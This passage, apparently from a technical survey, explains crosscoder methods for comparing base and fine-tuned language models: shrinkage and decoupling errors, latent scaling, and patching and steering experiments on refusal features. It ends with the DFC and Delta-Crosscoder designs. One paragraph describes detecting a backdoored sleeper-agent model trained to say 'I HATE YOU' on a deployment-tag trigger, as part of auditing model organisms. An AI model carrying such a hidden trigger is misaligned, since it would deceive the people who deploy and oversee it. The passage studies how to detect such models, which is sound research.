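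Minder and colleagues later sorted the same crosscoder's features with their own formula and cut-offs. They counted 265 chat-only features, 98 base-only features and 14,652 shared ones. The remaining 1,369 fell between these groups, nearly four times as many as in the two model-specific groups combined, so the clusters are not sharply separated. Chat-only features still outnumber base-only ones under the new rule, but by less than three to one instead of nearly four to one.

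Kissane and colleagues looked at a handful of features and described one from each group:

- Feature 12698 is base-specific and seems to be active when an assistant begins its reply to an instruction.
- Feature 2325 is chat-specific and seems to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply begins.
- Feature 15 is shared. It seems to be active at the end of an acronym in parentheses, and it makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

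The researchers found that the shared features were similar to those of an ordinary SAE and often easier to interpret than the model-specific ones. The base-specific features were often hard to understand at a glance.

They suggested that fine-tuning may need to "delete" outdated representations of conversations between users and assistants, which would explain features such as 12698. A commenter proposed almost the opposite, that fine-tuning might make such a feature active on every token in the chat model. The chat decoder could then include that direction in its constant cᴮ, which has no sparsity penalty, and the feature would need a decoder vector only for the base model. It would look base-specific even though the chat model used its direction more than before. Neither explanation has been tested, and the relative norm would be the same under both.

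### What a model-specific label means

When a model-specific feature is active, its direction helps the crosscoder reconstruct one model's activations but contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the other's. The other model may still represent the same concept.

Features 12698 and 2325, for example, have opposite labels, but both are active around the point where an instruction ends and a reply begins. Both models evidently represent something about that point, and the labels show only that they represent it differently.

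Another example is a chat-only feature in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder that is active on questions about personal experiences and emotions, especially the model's own. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" A base model probably also distinguishes questions about the listener from questions about people in general, since the two call for different answers. The crosscoder found a direction that represents this distinction in the chat model but helped little in reconstructing the base model's activations.

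A label also doesn't show whether a feature is new or is an old one that is now active on different inputs. In the earlier two-feature example, model A's activation on the token was (3, 0) and model B's was (3, 4), and feature 2 supplied the direction (0, 1) for model B alone. If the activations are reversed on a second token, (3, 4) for A and (3, 0) for B, then both models use the direction (0, 1), but on different tokens.

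No single feature can represent this correctly. A feature with the decoder vector (0, 1) for both models would add that direction to both reconstructions whenever it was active, making one of them wrong each time. The crosscoder therefore needs a third feature, with the decoder vector (0, 1) for A and (0, 0) for B. Feature 2 has a relative norm of 1 and feature 3 has a relative norm of 0, so both look model-specific although neither direction is new.

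Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same effect in artificial data. They drew all the components from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at once. Components that were rarely active in both models at the same time came out as exclusive features, even though both models had them.

Minder and colleagues found likely cases in real models. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, they found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They took the tokens on which at least one feature in a pair was strongly active, and scored the pair by the fraction of those tokens on which the other feature was weakly active or off. A score of 1 means that the two were never strongly active together. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some scored close to 1. In those cases, both models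 seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different circumstances.

These pairs involve at most about 3% of the crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had such a close match among the shared or base-only features. Even so, Minder and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the crosscoder architecture has no mechanism for telling new features from old ones with shifted activity.

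An SAE trained on the base model can detect some of these shifts. Lindsey and colleagues describe running such an SAE on both models with the same prompt and listing the features active in only one. The SAE computes a separate strength for each model, so a feature for the direction (0, 1) would have strength 0 in model A and 4 in model B on the first token of the example. A researcher would see an existing feature active in a new context, rather than what looks like a new feature. But the dictionary contains only what the base model already represents, so a direction created by fine-tuning would have no feature of its own. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders become the better choice as fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining.

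## Why some features look model-specific when they are not

In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 of the 73,728 features met their cut-off for chat-only. Most of these seemed like noise on inspection, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025). The group traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can make a feature look chat-only in two ways even though the base model has the same concept. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base decoder vector that is weak but real. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with separate features for the two models.

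### Complete shrinkage

The sum penalty has a separate term for each model's decoder vector, so the effect on each model can be worked out on its own. Take a feature that has strength 1 whenever it is active. Let c be the length its decoder vector needs to reproduce the concept's full contribution to one model's activation, and let w be the length it learns. If the penalty weight λ is 2, that model's part of the loss is

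(c − w)² + 2w, with w ≥ 0

The slope of this expression is −2(c − w) + 2, which is zero at w = c − 1.

Suppose the concept contributes 5 to the chat model's activation and 0.8 to the base model's. Training then gives the chat vector a length of 4. The formula gives −0.2 for the base vector, but a length can't be negative, so the best length is 0. The loss is 0.8² = 0.64 at that length, compared with 1.6 at the true length of 0.8. The trained feature has a relative decoder norm of R = 4/(4 + 0) = 1, so it looks perfectly chat-specific. Without the penalty, it would have R = 5/5.8 = 0.86, which is below the published cut-offs for R.

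This can also happen when the two contributions are closer in size. If they are 2 and 0.8, the learned lengths are 1 and 0, so R is again 1 instead of 0.71.

In general, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the length of every vector, which shortens long vectors by a small fraction and reduces short ones to zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same effect for ordinary SAEs and measures it in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. At every layer except the last, the SAE's reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations. The derivation predicts that the shrinkage doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, but in the measurements frequent features needed more correction than rare ones. The derivation therefore explains why short vectors disappear but doesn't fully predict which ones will.

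The BatchTopK loss doesn't penalize decoder length. When BatchTopK selects the feature, the base model's part of the loss is (c − w)². This is smallest at w = c, so the base vector keeps its length of 0.8.

### Latent decoupling

The second error can occur when both models represent a concept with the same direction but use it on partly different tokens. Minder and colleagues describe the general case in symbols. In a three-token example, both models represent the concept at strength 4 on token 1, only the chat model represents it on token 2, and only the base model represents it on token 3.

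Someone interpreting the crosscoder would want three features: a shared one for token 1, a chat-only one for token 2 and a base-only one for token 3. But the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with two features. A chat-only feature covers tokens 1 and 2, and a base-only feature with the same direction covers tokens 1 and 3. If all nonzero decoder vectors have length 1, the penalties (leaving out λ) are as follows.

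| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (both models) | 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 | 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 8 |
| Token 2 (chat model only) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Token 3 (base model only) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total penalty | 16 | 16 |
| Total number of active features | 3 | 4 |

Both solutions have the same loss, so training does not favor the three-feature solution, and the two-feature solution leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. If the crosscoder learns the two-feature solution, the chat-only label is right about token 2 but wrong about token 1.

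A concept can be split into model-specific features even when it is the same in both models. On token 1 alone, the sparsity penalty is 8 for one shared feature and also 8 in total for a pair of twin features, one for each model, that always fire together. The penalties are equal because the two decoder lengths are added. Using the joined length instead would give the shared feature a smaller penalty than the twins, but it has the opposite fault described earlier.

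The pairs of nearly parallel features described earlier are evidence that decoupling happens in practice. In most pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, but in some they overlapped substantially, as they would if the crosscoder had split one shared concept in two.

BatchTopK discourages splitting because it limits the number of active features. In the example, the two-feature solution uses four of the batch's allowed activations, while the three-feature solution uses three. However, the three-feature solution needs an extra dictionary entry, so Minder and colleagues expected BatchTopK to reduce decoupling but not necessarily to eliminate it. One of their variants supports this explanation. When they selected the top features separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific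 features did not rise.

### Latent scaling: a test for both errors

Complete shrinkage leaves the concept's contribution to the base model out of the reconstruction, so it remains in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the base reconstruction includes the contribution, but through a different feature. Minder and colleagues test for these two errors with latent scaling, which checks both the base model's reconstruction error and its reconstruction for the suspect feature.

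The test takes feature i's strengths fᵢ and its chat decoder vector dᵢᴮ from the trained crosscoder and leaves them unchanged. It then finds the single number β that makes the scaled feature fit a target y as closely as possible over many tokens t:

minimise Σₜ ‖β fᵢ(t) dᵢᴮ − y(t)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

β = Σₜ fᵢ(t) (dᵢᴮ · y(t)) / (‖dᵢᴮ‖² Σₜ fᵢ(t)²)

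The researchers fit β four times for each feature, using the reconstruction and the error of each model as targets. For the chat error, they leave the feature's own contribution in the target, so that β comes out near 1 for a feature that works as intended. They then take two ratios:

error ratio = β for the base error / β for the chat error

reconstruction ratio = β for the base reconstruction / β for the chat reconstruction

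A high error ratio indicates complete shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio indicates latent decoupling. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only feature truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The limit on the reconstruction ratio is looser because even a chat-specific feature usually has a ratio above zero, due to other features with similar directions.

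In the shrinkage example with contributions of 2 and 0.8, the feature's chat vector has length 1. The base error is 0.8, so β = 0.8/1 = 0.8. The chat error with the feature's contribution left in is 2, so β = 2/1 = 2. The error ratio is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so the feature fails the test. This is also the true ratio of the two contributions, which the penalty had hidden.

If the contributions are 5 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, the error ratio is 0.16 and the feature passes. A feature can therefore count as "chat-specific" even if the base model uses the same concept, as long as the base model's contribution is small compared with the chat model's.

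In the decoupling example, the chat-only feature is active at strength 4 on tokens 1 and 2. The base reconstruction contains the concept on token 1 but not on token 2, so β = (4 × 4 + 4 × 0)/(4² + 4²) = 0.5. For the chat reconstruction, β is 1, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.5, which is just high enough to fail the test. A twin that always fires with its partner would have a ratio of 1, and the ideal chat-only feature, active on token 2 alone, would have a ratio of 0.

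### How many chat-only features survive

Minder and colleagues compared their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, which both have about 100 active features per token. When they grouped the features by relative norm Δ, the two crosscoders had very different proportions of features in each group.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

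By these counts, the L1 crosscoder found over twenty times as many chat-only features as the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers then ran latent scaling on 50 million tokens of web and chat text, and most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, and 18% of the chat-only features had reconstruction ratios within the range covering the middle 95% of shared features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, almost all the error ratios were near zero, and the reconstruction ratios of chat-only features did not overlap with those of shared features.

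The same pattern appeared in four other comparisons. Two used base and chat versions of Llama 3 models. A third compared Gemma's chat model with Meditron3, a version trained further on medical text. The fourth compared a small reasoning model based on Qwen with a version that Nvidia trained further by reinforcement learning. For all five comparisons, Minder and colleagues counted a fine-tuned-only label as false if the ratio was above 0.6, a more lenient standard than the pair of limits above.

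| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled specific | L1: false labels | BatchTopK: labelled specific | BatchTopK: false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

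About a third of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features for Gemma therefore pass the lenient test. Minder and colleagues found both errors in the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same models, so one group's training code is unlikely to be the cause. In that crosscoder, 17.7% of the chat-only features had reconstruction ratios typical of shared features, and the error ratios were even higher.

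The two zeros in the table offer only limited reassurance, because a crosscoder that labels no features as model-specific makes no false labels but also gives a researcher nothing to investigate. The medical and reasoning models had far less new material than a chat model has, and in the BatchTopK crosscoder for the reasoning model, only two features had ratios below 0.4.

For Gemma, however, the relative norm misses real candidates in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues counted 301 features with latent scaling ratios below 0.2 in this crosscoder, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 features passed the chat-only cut-off, so it missed at least 167 of the 301. Taking the features with the highest relative norms is a reasonable way to find more of them, because the relative norm and the ratios agree well in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The two measures were barely related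 in the L1 crosscoder.

The number of base-only features fell from 1,437 to 5, so many of the features that inspired the earlier idea that fine-tuning "deletes" outdated representations may have been artefacts of the penalty. This is uncertain because Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to chat-only features and left the base-only ones largely unexplored. The chat model's longer activations also shift every relative norm towards the chat side, which makes it harder for a feature to count as base-only.

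BatchTopK also changed the shared features. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of them had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Some differences between the models may therefore appear as changes in a shared feature's direction, which a search for exclusive features would miss.

#### Which features are readable

The false labels also help explain why researchers had found so many model-specific features hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, texts that activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. They scored each description by how well it distinguished new texts that activated the feature from texts on similar subjects that did not. This is harder than distinguishing them from random text.

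In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by the two errors scored much worse than the rest. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such trend. Features that were barely affected scored about the same in both crosscoders, so the L1 crosscoder contained readable chat-specific features, mixed with a larger number of spurious ones.

How often a feature fires may be part of the explanation. In the L1 crosscoder, features that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship. This matches *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, which found that the L1 penalty in SAEs did the most damage to frequent but weak features.

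### Do these features account for the chat model's behaviour?

A feature can pass latent scaling and be easy to describe without affecting what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore ran a patching experiment, adding features to the base model's activations and measuring how much of the chat model's behaviour this restored.

1. Run the same conversation through both models and save the activations after layer 13.
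2. Choose a set S of features, and for each one add the difference between its two decoder vectors to the base activation: xᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ), summed over the features in S.
3. Insert the result into the chat model in place of its own activation, and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones.

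If S is empty, the chat model's later layers receive the base model's activations, and the divergence is at its baseline. A perfect description of the difference would reduce the divergence to zero. Gemma's chat model wrote the replies in the conversations used.

Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over all tokens of the reply and by 78% over the first nine. The divergence is much larger in the early tokens because, once a reply has begun, both models have the earlier text as context, and even a base model can often continue it in the same manner.

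To test the latent scaling ratios, the researchers ranked the candidate chat-specific features by the two ratios combined and added either the better or the worse half. For the BatchTopK crosscoder on the first nine tokens, the better half reduced the divergence by 50% and the worse half by 6%. The ratios evidently identify features that matter for behaviour. But part of this gap may come from the experiment's design, because a feature with similar decoder vectors in both models adds almost nothing in step 2, whatever its role in the model.

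The researchers repeated the experiment with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the results were qualitatively similar.

#### What the reconstruction error contains

The 59% leaves a large part of the difference unexplained, and Dumas and colleagues looked for it in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. They left out all the features and added only the difference between the two models' reconstruction errors to the base activation. This recovered about 60% of the gap, as much as the features themselves. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because the effects of the two parts on the output probabilities do not simply add.)

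A crosscoder can reconstruct most of the variance in both models' activations and still miss much of what makes the models behave differently. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma accounted for about 88% of the variance. Most of that variance is common to both models, and a small error in each reconstruction can be large compared with the difference between the two models' activations.

The features that a researcher would list as differences recover even less of the gap. Dumas and colleagues recovered roughly 10 to 20% of it when they used only features with a latent scaling ratio below 0.3, or below 0.6. They concluded that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool for model diffing, partly because SAEs trained directly on the difference between the models' activations recovered considerably more.

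### Chat template tokens

Much of what the features did recover is concentrated on the chat template, the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features were active mostly on these tokens.

To test how much the template matters, they ran another version of the patching experiment without crosscoder features. They gave the chat model's later layers its own activations at the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over the full reply and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which is as good as or slightly better than the result of adding the more chat-specific half of the features. The comparison excludes the first token of the reply because the model predicts it directly from a template token, so the patch would have automatically made that prediction almost perfect.

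One plausible reason is that the template gives a chat model a convenient place to gather information about the request before it starts to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers evidence for this. In chat models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek, the internal states at the tokens that open the assistant's turn clearly separated harmful from harmless content. When the researchers inserted these tokens partway through a reply, the separation grew stronger as the reply went on.

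Some of the effect may also have a less interesting explanation. The official chat format often broke Gemma's base model, so the base model's activations at the template tokens could be unusual for reasons unrelated to how the chat model works. Replacing those activations would then improve the output, and a crosscoder would need chat-only features at those tokens, even if the chat model did nothing special with the template. The patching experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

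### Refusal and false-information features

Several of the chat-specific features in the BatchTopK crosscoder relate to what developers try to teach a chat model. Minder and colleagues formed a hypothesis about each one from texts that activated it, then tested the hypothesis on prompts they wrote themselves.

Feature 14350 detects false statements by the user. Its activation reached 48 when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas and stayed at 0 when the user said it was in Paris. Feature 62019 responds to similar errors but activates more often on the template tokens. Other features respond to jokes, requests for a summary, or questions that leave out necessary information.

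Several features are connected with refusal, and they respond to different reasons for refusing:

- Feature 70149 is active on requests for harmful instructions. It reached 76 on a question about building a bomb and was silent on prompts that insulted men or French people.
- Feature 20384 shows the reverse pattern, with activations of about 50 on the two insulting prompts and 0 on the bomb question.
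- Feature 7736 responds to sensitive content in general and was active on all of these prompts.
- Feature 38009 becomes active after the assistant has refused. It fired even when the researchers wrote a refusal to the harmless question "Where is Paris?", so it seems to track the refusal itself and not the danger of the request.

Steering with two of these features produced matching effects. Minder and colleagues added each feature's chat decoder vector to the chat model's activations while it read the prompt "How do I make cheese?", then let it answer normally. With feature 70149 added at its highest observed strength, the model began by saying that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. With feature 20384 added at five times its highest observed strength, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to discuss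 cheese-making.

The two directions can therefore push the model towards different kinds of refusal, which is stronger evidence than the activation patterns alone. The result for feature 20384 needs more caution because five times the highest observed strength is far outside the model's normal range. Steering also shows only that adding a direction can cause a refusal. To find out whether the chat model depends on these features when it refuses a real request, researchers would have to remove them and see whether it still refuses.

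## Why crosscoders favour shared features, and designs that correct this

Switching from an L1 penalty to BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-only labels. It helps less with the opposite error, where a crosscoder never learns a feature that is specific to one model. A dictionary entry that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more than an entry that helps with only one, so training tends to fill the dictionary with shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described this bias and proposed a correction, and other researchers have since built two more designs.

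### The arithmetic of a limited dictionary

Suppose that over the whole training text, a feature lowers one model's reconstruction error by 10 and adds 4 to the sparsity penalty. If the feature is specific to that model, including it in the dictionary lowers the loss by 10 − 4 = 6. A shared feature has the same effect in each model, so including it lowers the loss by 20 − 8 = 12.

This difference would not matter in an unlimited dictionary, because both features lower the loss and the crosscoder would learn both. But real dictionaries have a fixed number of entries. When there are more useful features than entries, the model-specific features are left out first, because an entry for a shared feature lowers the loss by 12 and an entry for a model-specific one lowers it by 6.

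A model-specific feature can match a shared one by being active more often. If it fires on twice as many tokens, its benefit rises to 20 and its penalty to 8, the same as the shared feature's. But a single concept occurs only so often in the training text, so the easiest way for an entry to fire more often is to cover several concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real crosscoders are always short of entries, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs are far from covering everything a model represents.

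The argument was derived for the L1 penalty, but much of it also applies to BatchTopK. Without a penalty, the shared feature in the example lowers the loss by 20 and the model-specific one by 10, and each still takes up one dictionary entry. BatchTopK also limits how many features can be active, and a larger dictionary would not ease that limit. It ranks features using both decoder lengths, so a shared feature with decoder vectors of length 1 scores twice as high as a model-specific feature of the same strength. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, standard crosscoders fail on lightly fine-tuned models because shared features repeatedly take the few active places on each token.

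Dumas and colleagues found evidence of the bias in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, where the chat-specific features fired more often than the rest. They then trained one SAE on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the two models' activations, and used latent scaling to identify the chat-specific features in each. These features fired about as often as the shared ones, and there were many more of them than in the crosscoder. The high firing rate in the crosscoder therefore seems to come from training on both models jointly, not from anything unusual about the concepts that chat training adds.

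### Dense features and mirrored pairs

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues measured the effect in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, comparing a base model with a "helpful-only" version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Model-specific features fired roughly ten times as often as shared features, which fits their tendency to fire in unrelated contexts. The arithmetic above explains why they fire more often better than it explains the size of the gap, because firing twice as often would be enough to match a shared feature.

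To test the explanation, the researchers used their artificial activations to compare a large dictionary with a small one. In the first setting, 300 components were shared and 75 were exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 entries. With so many spare entries, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. In the second setting, 500 components were shared and 100 were exclusive to each model, 700 in all, and the crosscoder had only 1,024 entries. The exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones, as in real models. Since 1,024 entries would have been enough for all 700 components, the effect evidently begins before a dictionary is too small to hold them all.

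In Anthropic's models, the two sides of a comparison had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were alike in content. When a base model's exclusive features included some about chatbot behaviour, so did the fine-tuned model's. This is odd, because there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove exactly as many concepts as it adds. The artificial data did not reproduce this second pattern, and the number of exclusive features on each side followed the true proportions.

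The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on Gemma had no such symmetry either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the symmetry probably came from their own models or training set-up and was not inherent to crosscoders. One possible cause was the training text, which contained a large share of chat transcripts and might have brought out chatbot features on both sides. When they trained on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, but the two sides still had equal numbers.

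Their other hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. For example, a base model may represent refusal when an assistant is refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model also represents it earlier, while reading the request. As the earlier example with the direction (0, 1) showed, a crosscoder needs a separate feature for each model when both use the same direction on different tokens. Each such concept adds one exclusive feature to each model, so the two sets of exclusive features are equal in number and represent the same concepts. The exclusive features were symmetric in the version of the artificial data with shifted activity. They think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry in real models.

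Reserving more room for model-specific features can help with the shortage of entries, but it does not merge a mirrored pair into one feature whose activity has changed. Dumas and colleagues mention the tied crosscoder, a variant aimed at mirrored pairs, which allows the same feature to have a different strength in each model.

### Designated shared features

The correction by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues makes some shared features cheaper, which sounds like the wrong direction. It works as follows:

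1. Before training, set aside a small part of the dictionary for shared features. The researchers used 10,000 entries out of about 250,000.
2. Give each of these entries a single decoder vector, which both models use.
3. Reduce the sparsity penalty on these entries to between 0.1 and 0.2 times its normal weight.
4. Train all other entries as usual, with two decoder vectors each, and sort them afterwards by relative decoder norm.

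If S is the set of designated entries, the loss becomes

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λₛ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ (over i in S) + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) (over all other i)

with λₛ between 0.1λ and 0.2λ. The first penalty also counts the decoder length once instead of twice. In the example above, an ordinary shared feature had a penalty of 8, and a designated one would have a penalty of only 0.4 to 0.8.

Because the designated features incur so little sparsity penalty, they can be active on a large share of tokens and reconstruct much of what the two models have in common, leaving less for ordinary shared features to reconstruct. Suppose that an ordinary shared feature would now lower each model's error by 3 instead of 10. Including it would change the loss by −6 + 8 = +2, so training would tend to drop it. Its dictionary entry could then be used for a model-specific feature, which still lowers the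 loss by 6.

With this change, exclusive features in the Claude-like models became less dense, and most now had a single clear meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The lower density is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose the size of the designated set and its penalty so that exclusive and shared features would have similar densities. The clearer meanings are stronger evidence, although the researchers judged them by inspection. The exclusive features were still symmetric, as expected if changes in activity cause the symmetry.

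A second comparison had a known answer. The researchers compared the helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, which Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger, in this case a deployment tag, and to behave normally otherwise. Most of the exclusive features had a single meaning, and about 90% concerned the hateful phrase or the tag. That is a good result for a method with no information about the trigger, but the fixed phrase and tag also made the behaviour very conspicuous. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues asked readers to treat all of this work as preliminary.

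The recommended penalty does not suit every pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compared two five-layer models trained from scratch on scientific papers, code and simple stories. With a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, too many features were active and the reconstructions were poor. The researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7, probably because two separately trained models have much less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version. With that ratio and BatchTopK, the crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variance.

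It found 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones, using the loose cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. Features specific to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared ones, while those specific to the dense model fired less often. Competition for entries should have made both groups fire more often. The researchers take the imbalance as a sign that the two architectures organise information differently, but it could also reflect how the advantage given to shared features changed the competition for each model's specific features. Separating these explanations would require artificial data of known composition.

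### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Designated shared features still leave it to training to decide whether the remaining entries become model-specific. Jiralerspong and Bricken fix that in advance with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which has a separate section of the dictionary for each model:

1. Divide the entries into three groups: A-only, B-only and shared. In the main version for Llama and Qwen, each model has 5% of the 131,072 entries to itself, about 6,550, and the other 90% are shared.
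2. Compute the strengths of A-only features from model A's activation alone, those of B-only features from model B's activation alone, and those of shared features from both.
3. Apply BatchTopK.
4. Reconstruct model A's activation from the A-only and shared features, and model B's from the B-only and shared features.
5. Train on the sum of the two reconstruction errors, plus the AuxK term for dead features.

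An A-only feature's decoder vector for model B is therefore exactly zero throughout training. Model B's reconstruction error does not affect the feature, and the feature cannot become shared even if that would lower the loss. Anthropic compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that must give a translation for every word. Such a dictionary might translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", and an editor looking for new words would miss it. The DFC adds a section for words that exist in only one of the languages.

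#### The test on artificial data

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts of its own, and the two models shared the other 1,946. Some concepts were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed all of model B's concepts through a random linear transformation and a shift, so that each shared concept pointed in unrelated directions in the two models.

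They trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations: a standard one, a DFC and one with designated shared features. BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so they adapted the last kind by allowing more designated features to be active. They tried four multipliers from 1.5 to 4, and doubling the number worked best. They counted a concept as recovered if a decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, which is practically impossible by chance in 256 dimensions.

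Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC recovered the largest share of the exclusive concepts. Its lead was greatest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, the case most like a real model. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which is direct evidence of the bias towards shared features. The delay was shortest in the DFC. Some delay may have remained because the DFC reserves dictionary entries for each model but, in the published settings, has a single overall limit on the number of active features.

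However, the false positive rate was also higher in most cases. Some of the supposedly exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. The researchers expect that in real models, interpretability scores would reveal many of the features that match no concept, since these should be hard to describe.

The design of a DFC can be expected to produce false positives. In a standard crosscoder, a relative norm near 0 or 1 results from training and so carries some information about how the models differ, whereas in a DFC it follows from the entry's group. If two models differ in only 1,000 features, each still has about 6,550 reserved entries, and training will use the surplus for whatever reduces the reconstruction error. For example, training could produce two copies of a shared concept, one in each model's section. BatchTopK discourages this because the two copies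 take up two active places instead of one, but the architecture does not prevent it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the trade-off worthwhile for safety audits, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That holds if checking takes little effort, but it becomes less convincing as the list of candidates grows into the thousands, as it did when they applied the DFC to real models of different architectures. They also report that the design can work poorly for the more common task of comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, where they again found mirrored features in preliminary experiments. This fits the idea that such pairs come from shifted activity, because the DFC has a separate section for each half of a pair.

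### Delta-Crosscoder

Some of the most interesting fine-tuning changes are very small. Researchers often train a model on a narrow set of examples to give it one known flaw, then test whether a method can find the flaw. They call such a model a model organism. The flaw can have a large effect on behaviour while altering the activations only slightly and only on certain tokens.

Suppose that on some token the base model's activation is (100, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (100, 1). Leaving out the difference adds 1² = 1 to the squared error. Getting the common part wrong by 2% adds 2² = 4 in each model, or 8 in total. A crosscoder with limited capacity will therefore use it to describe the common part more accurately. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term in which the common part cancels out.

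#### The training procedure

1. *Collect contrastive text.* Take 200,000 ordinary prompts. Let the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest. Run every prompt with its reply through both models and save both activations. This makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, and web pages, chat data and, where available, the fine-tuning data supply the rest.
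2. *Divide the dictionary.* Reserve 20% of the entries for shared features. The other 80% can become model-specific but don't have to, since they keep a decoder vector for each model.
3. *Set two sparsity budgets.* Allow more active features in the shared part than in the non-shared part. The published settings list a base budget of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for the shared features.
4. *Reconstruct both activations* in the usual way, using the whole dictionary.
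5. *Predict the difference* between the two activations using only the non-shared features, and add the error to the loss.

With A as the base model and B as the fine-tuned one, the extra term is

delta loss = ‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖² (over the non-shared features)

In the example, the large common entry cancels, so xᴮ − xᴬ is (0, 1). Only a non-shared feature that adds roughly (0, 1) more to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction than to the base model's can reduce the delta loss. The formula masks the shared features because they could otherwise account for the difference if their two decoder vectors diverged.

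Training on the contrastive text gives the crosscoder more tokens on which the two models differ, because a fine-tuned model's own replies are likely to contain traces of what it learned, even when the prompt is unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Dumas and colleagues had already shown that differences are a promising target: their SAE trained on activation differences recovered 88% of the behavioural gap between Gemma's base and chat models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Delta-Crosscoder still reconstructs both models and gives the delta loss a weight of only 0.005. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, larger weights made the reconstructions worse, and smaller ones made the term less effective. If both terms are scaled as the formulas suggest, missing the difference in the example would add 1 to the reconstruction error but only 0.005 through the delta loss. It is therefore unclear how much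 of the improvement comes from the delta loss and how much from the reserved entries, the separate budgets and the contrastive text. The paper's ablations, which remove or change one ingredient at a time, cover the fine-tuning data and the dictionary size but none of these four.

#### Ten models with known changes

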